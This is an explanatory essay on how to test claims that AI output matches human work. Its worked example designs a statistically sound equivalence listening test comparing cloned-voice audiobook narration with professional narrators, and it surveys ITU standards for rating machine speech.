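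The machine can write more than 100 manuscripts, but in this example it would need about 100,000 to produce one as good as the best human manuscript, and someone would have to find it. If the machine's best work is as variable as people's, the human advantage disappears. A win rate over random pairs doesn't measure how variable each side's work is or how good its best work is, so it can't settle whether AI matches people in a field that depends on a few exceptional works.

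### Results that need no raters

Some work, such as a mathematical proof, is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. Software such as Lean can check a formal version of a proof step by step. OpenAI reports that an internal version of GPT-5.5 found a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before a given pattern has to appear, and that Lean verified the proof.

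When AI is used to improve a mathematical bound, the human baseline is the best existing result. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240. GPT-6 Astra then helped prove a bound of 186. Asking a panel whether this proof reads as well as a human one would not help determine which result is stronger.

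Programs can often be tested in the same way, by running them. Artificial Analysis describes one benchmark that checks whether an AI agent left a company's databases in the correct final state, and another with its own tests for each task. It also runs a legal benchmark that gives no credit to a document containing a material falsehood, even if it meets every other criterion. These checks catch errors that a rater could miss in a persuasive piece of work.

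A program can pass its tests and still be badly written, so FrontierCode, another benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, grades an AI's change to a piece of software on whether the software's maintainers would accept it. That is a judgement, so for that part of the result it matters who is judging and what they compare the work with.

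## What would a sound test of a parity claim look like?

Suppose an audiobook publisher wants to advertise that listeners like its synthetic narration as much as a professional narrator's. Four of its narrators have agreed to let it clone their voices. Before anyone hears a clip, the publisher has to write down every choice that could change the result.

### Turning the slogan into a question

"Like as much" is a claim about preference, so listeners don't need to guess which reading is the machine's. They hear the same passage twice, once from the narrator and once from the clone of that narrator's voice, in random order. Then they pick the reading they would rather go on listening to. They have to pick one, so ties can't inflate the machine's result. If they like the two equally, the machine will get about 50% of the choices.

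Because both readings use the same voice, the test measures delivery. If the publisher wanted to sell a new voice of its own, listeners would compare different voices, and the claim would also cover how much they liked each one.

"As much as" is an equivalence claim. A publisher that would also accept the AI doing better should claim "at least as much" and run a non-inferiority test instead.

### Choosing the margin

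The publisher decides that a share between 45% and 55% counts as equal. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a primer for psychologists, recommends basing such limits on the smallest difference that would matter.

One way to find that difference is to ask the people affected. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes patients with back pain who mark its intensity on a 100-millimetre line. A difference of 9 millimetres matters because patients then start to say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". The publisher could run a similar pilot with pairs of human narrators, asking customers which they prefer and whether they would mind getting the other one. If customers rarely mind when preferences split 55 to 45, the margin reflects what they care about.

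Researchers more often derive the margin from the ratings themselves. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, because that is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and smaller than the typical disagreement between raters. These reasons describe how noisy the ratings are but don't show that a reader would not care about a 3-point difference. The paper also reports results for margins of 5 and 7 points, which helps readers who would accept a wider one.

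### How many judgements?

If the true share is 50%, the number of independent judgements the publisher needs is

n = p(1 − p) × (z₁ + z₂)² / m²

Here p is the true share (0.5), so the variance of a single choice, p(1 − p), is 0.25. The margin m is 0.05. The value z₁ depends on the accepted risk of wrongly declaring parity. For a 5% risk it is 1.645, the point on the normal curve with 5% of the area beyond it.

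The value z₂ sets the power, the probability of confirming parity when it is real. The publisher wants 90% power, so it accepts a 10% risk of missing real parity. That risk is split equally between estimates that are too high and estimates that are too low, so each side gets 5% and z₂ is also 1.645. The test therefore needs 0.25 × 10.82 / 0.0025, or about 1,080 judgements.

z₂ is easy to get wrong. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a paper on testing whether shrunken AI models still match the originals, puts the whole risk on one side. For the audiobook test, that formula gives about 860 judgements, which would provide 80% power instead of the intended 90%.

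The calculation also assumes exact equality. If the machine's true share is 48%, a test with 1,080 judgements will confirm parity only about 63% of the time, and 90% power would take about 2,380. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* points out that the required number of judgements grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin. A publisher that suspects its clones are slightly worse than the narrators should plan for the larger test.

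Each listener will judge 20 pairs, and one person's answers tend to be alike. At a within-listener correlation of 0.05, the publisher has to multiply the number of judgements by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. That gives about 2,110 judgements, or 106 listeners.

A real test suggests that assuming a correlation of 0.05 between one listener's answers is slightly optimistic. In *TontaubeV1* (2026), which introduces a speech system of that name, 40 people each compared ten pairs of book passages read by that system and a rival, both cloning the same voice. Listeners preferred TontaubeV1 in 281 of 400 pairs (70%). The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for similarity among each person's answers, runs from 64.2% to 75.7%. It is wider than it would be if the answers were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.07. At that value, the audiobook test needs 127 listeners.

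The correlation would probably be much higher for a new voice, because a listener who dislikes the voice will reject it every time. At a correlation of 0.2, the test would need about 260 listeners.

### Passages are a sample too

Biologists who play recorded calls to wild primates have the same problem. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to these experiments, warns that a researcher who tests 40 animals with two recordings can draw conclusions only about those two recordings, not about the types of call they represent.

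The same applies to book passages, since answers about one passage tend to be alike. If each listener makes k judgements, each passage receives r, and the correlations are ρ₁ within listeners and ρ₂ within passages, the multiplier becomes

1 + (k − 1)ρ₁ + (r − 1)ρ₂

The table shows what this does to the test if both correlations are 0.05 and each listener hears 20 pairs.

| Different passages | Judgements needed | Listeners needed |
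|---|---|---|
| 50 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 100 | 4,480 | 224 |
| 200 | 2,820 | 141 |
| 400 | 2,380 | 119 |
| A new one for every judgement | 2,110 | 106 |

Fifty passages would leave too much uncertainty, however many people listened, because passages differ from one another. The publisher therefore uses 400 passages, 100 from each narrator, and 120 listeners, with six judgements per passage.

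The narrators are also a sample. If the machine's true share varies between narrators with a standard deviation of five points, a claim about professional narrators in general would need at least 11 of them, even with unlimited listeners and passages. Having tested only four, the publisher should limit its claim to those narrators.

### Recordings and hard passages

The publisher takes the passages from the four narrators' finished but unreleased audiobooks. This costs nothing extra, and no speech system can have trained on those recordings. The clones read the same chapters in full, so they have the same context as the narrators. The publisher then cuts the same one-minute passages from both readings at paragraph breaks.

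Both sets of clips should go through the same processing. *TontaubeV1* shortened long pauses in its own system's recordings and used software to raise their sample rate to 48 kilohertz, while the rival's stayed at 44.1. Listeners were told to ignore recording quality, and a 70% preference is probably too large for the processing to explain. But a test with a margin of five points could easily give the wrong result because of such differences in processing.

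The publisher chooses the first 400 passages at random to represent typical material. For a second set of 400, its audio editors listen to the clones reading other books and note where they go wrong, such as conversations among several characters, foreign names or sarcasm. They then look for new passages of the same kinds, without hearing the clones read them. *Audiobook-CC* (2025), which compares several AI narration systems, similarly reports narration, dialogue and whole chapters separately. Its own system outscored a rival, CosyVoice 2, by 0.15 points on narration, 0.09 on dialogue and 0.25 on chapters, differences that a single average would not show.

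A separate panel of 120 hears each set, and the publisher will make its claim without qualification only if the machine passes both tests. Requiring two passes lowers the probability of confirming parity when it exists from 90% to about 81%. Increasing each panel to 148 would bring that probability back to 90%.

### Checking the panel

The listeners are adults who have finished at least three audiobooks in the past year, because the claim is about the publisher's customers. King notes that researchers with a specific product in mind normally recruit a sample of its users.

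Customers who click at random would also split 50 to 50, so each listener gets three anchor pairs mixed in with the others. Each anchor pair compares the narrator's recording with a copy in which an editor has moved some of the pauses. In a pilot, the publisher adjusts these changes until about 60% of customers prefer the original. The test is void unless the panel as a whole prefers the originals significantly more than half the time. With 360 anchor judgements, an attentive panel would pass this check about 98% of the time. Subtler changes that led only 55% of customers to prefer the original would match the margin better, but the check would then need about 860 independent anchor judgements.

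*Hearing's Blind Spots* (Gupta, 2026) shows that identifying an obvious anchor does not prove a test can detect subtler differences. Gupta deleted detail from synthetic speech to see how much could go unnoticed. As the only listener, Gupta correctly identified all six anchors, which had lost 30% of their detail at random. But each of the other conditions also had only six trials, so the listener had to get all six right to beat chance at the usual 5% level. Someone who is right 80% of the time would do that only about one time in four. Gupta therefore does not claim that any amount of deletion is inaudible.

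The publisher also has to decide which listeners to exclude. *TTS-Guard* (2026), a study of a method for proving ownership of speech models, excluded people who failed a hearing test, failed more than 10% of the attention checks, or rated the hidden anchors more than 1.5 points away from the panel's average. It excluded four of 24 recruits, two for attention and two for their anchor ratings. The first two rules are sound, but the third removes people for disagreeing with the panel, which the ITU forbids in its strictest broadcast tests.

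The publisher therefore excludes only people who fail the hearing test, a headphone check or an attention check, and does so before looking at their preferences. If it loses one person in six, as *TTS-Guard* did, it needs to recruit 144 people for each panel of 120.

### Analysing and wording the result

The publisher files its plan with an outside registry that records the date. Gupta did not describe his study as preregistered, because no independent party had timestamped the planning documents and the plan had changed after early results came in.

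The analysis produces a 90% confidence interval for the machine's share of choices, allowing for correlation between choices made by the same listener or about the same passage. Cooper and colleagues list the binomial test as suitable for paired comparisons, but that test treats every choice as independent. Here it would give an interval of about ±1.7 percentage points instead of ±2.5, so the machine could pass with a share of 46.7% when it should need 47.5%.

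The publisher can write its conclusions before it has any data. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* points out that a study can pass both an ordinary test for a difference and an equivalence test, only one, or neither. The table gives a wording for each kind of result.

| 90% interval for the machine's share | Accurate wording |
|---|---|
| 48% to 53% | Customers liked the synthetic narration as much as the narrators', within five points either way |
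| 45.5% to 49.5% | Customers slightly preferred the narrators, by less than the margin set in advance |
| 44% to 51% | The test did not settle the question |
| 43% to 48% | Customers preferred the narrators, possibly by more than the margin |
| 38% to 43% | Customers preferred the narrators by more than the margin |
| 52% to 57% | Customers preferred the synthetic narration |
| Any, if the panel missed the anchors | No result |

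With an interval of 44% to 51%, customers may prefer the narrators by up to six points, so describing the result as "no significant difference" is true but misleading.

If the machine passes on typical passages but fails on hard ones, the publisher can still say that customers liked it as much as a human narrator for ordinary narration, as long as the publisher also reports the failure on hard passages.

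### What to report

ITU-T's *Mean Opinion Score (MOS) interpretation and reporting* (P.800.2) sets out the minimum information that should accompany a mean opinion score. Fora Soft, a video software company, summarises this as the method, scale, panel and conditions. Cooper and colleagues ask for the number of listeners, samples per system and ratings per sample, as well as the statistical test, the exact question, and the range and steps of any rating scale.

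These lists suit any listening test. Readers of a parity claim also need:

- the margin, the reason for it and the date when the publisher fixed it
- the version of the speech system, and whether anyone discarded or regenerated clips
- who the narrators were, and how the publisher recorded and processed both sets of clips
- how the publisher chose the passages, with separate results for typical and hard ones
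- how many people it recruited and how many it removed under each rule
- the panel's result on the anchors
- the confidence interval and both correlations

The within-listener correlation also shows whether the audience is split. If half the customers nearly always choose the machine and half nearly always choose the narrator, the correlation will be close to 1, and the publisher would do better to offer both versions.

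The publisher should also release the clips and the individual answers, as Microsoft did with its translations in 2018. Other researchers could then rerun the comparison with different listeners or a narrower margin.

### Where the standards stand

No ITU standard yet describes such a test. The telephone procedures in P.800 date from 1996, and P.800.2 dates from 2016. In September 2025, the ITU's Study Group 12 approved work on a new standard, P.MLS. According to ITU-T's *Quality of speech generated with machine learning techniques* (2025), the standard is meant to cover speech from codecs, noise removal, text-to-speech and spoken chatbots. Its editors, who include Sebastian Möller of the Technical University of Berlin, plan to identify how such speech affects listeners and define test methods to match. The work is due to finish in 2027. In May 2026, TU Berlin's *Proposal for a machine-learning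 speech dataset for subjective quality assessment addressing P.MLS* (2026) offered a collection of machine-made speech to support it.

In June 2026 ITU-T began work on P.PTQ, which concerns how people should rate machine-written text. According to *Subjective evaluation of text quality in passive applications* (2026), it will cover summaries, translations and text that a model writes from notes, and is due in December 2027. Raters will judge the text both by itself and against its source, for truthfulness as well as style. P.PTQ excludes chatbots, but P.852, *Subjective quality evaluation of text-based chatbots* (2022), already covers text-based ones.

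Work on conversational AI has moved more slowly. Study Group 12 registered E.AIQ in September 2020 to define performance indicators for an "Artificial Intelligence Quotient" that would be used to compare systems. An earlier ITU-T entry listed 2025 as the target, but ITU-T's *Framework for quality evaluation of conversational AI (C-AI) system* (2020) now lists 2026. ITU-T's *Documents Temporaires (GEN)* (2026) includes a new draft dated 15 June 2026, and the study group plans to meet next in January 2027.

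The group finished one related standard in June 2026, P.566, *Single-ended machine-learning-based models for multi-dimensional speech quality analysis* (ITU-T, 2026). It describes a software model that predicts how listeners would rate a telephone signal, including its noisiness and loudness. The model was not designed to judge whether a narrator's delivery is convincing.

The summaries of P.MLS, P.PTQ and E.AIQ do not mention human baselines or equivalence margins, so the finished standards may leave those choices to whoever makes a parity claim. In a call for papers for a special issue of *Computer Speech & Language*, Le Maguer (2025) argues that MOS and MUSHRA were designed to measure transmission quality, and that people should now judge both human and synthetic speech by how well it does its job, such as narrating an audiobook. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (2026), a paper on a competition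 for software that predicts ratings, reports that other researchers have told the organisers that the main problems in speech evaluation remain unsolved.

### Is it practical?

The first objection is cost. Each listener hears 23 pairs of one-minute clips, which takes about an hour including the checks. At the $25 an hour that *TTS-Guard* paid, 144 recruits cost $3,600, or $7,200 for both sets of passages. A publisher can afford that, but not every student can. A smaller team can make a weaker claim. Doubling the margin to ten points either side cuts the number of judgements by three quarters, to about 530, or 27 listeners before allowing for variation between passages.

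Shorter sessions can also save money, depending on how much it costs to recruit and screen each person. If each person judged 10 pairs instead of 20, the test would need about 1,750 judgements instead of 2,380, but 175 people instead of 119. *How Many Participants?* (Miller, 2023) found the same pattern in simulations of reaction-time experiments, where many participants doing a few trials each usually gave more power than a few participants doing many.

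A second objection is that a sentence has no single correct reading, so there is nothing to measure the machine against. This is a serious problem for tests that score a reading by its likeness to a reference, but in the audiobook test a listener can prefer one of two quite different readings without deciding which is correct. Because readings vary, one of the machine's may be unusually good by chance, so the publisher should test its first attempt at each passage, unless the finished audiobooks will also go through a selection step.

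The design uses editors to find the hard passages and customers to make the final judgment. This addresses the possible objections that expert listeners are unlike customers and that customers miss what experts hear. King notes that expert listeners can often trace an error to its cause, which helps during development, but that they are usually the system's own developers and therefore biased.

The hardest objection is that systems change faster than anyone can test them. The publisher can reuse its plan and anchors for each new version and pay only for new listeners. But it will need new passages once the books are on sale, because later systems may have been trained on the old ones.

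An AI judge would be quicker. *TontaubeV1* used Google's Gemini to compare its system with further rivals on the same 400 passages. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends collecting answers from both people and the model, and relying on the model only if an equivalence test shows that the two give nearly the same result. That test applies to the versions that people heard, and a new version may have faults that the judge overlooks. The publisher could therefore use the judge to spot a decline, but not to renew its parity claim. Until customers have heard the new version, the advertisement should name the old one.
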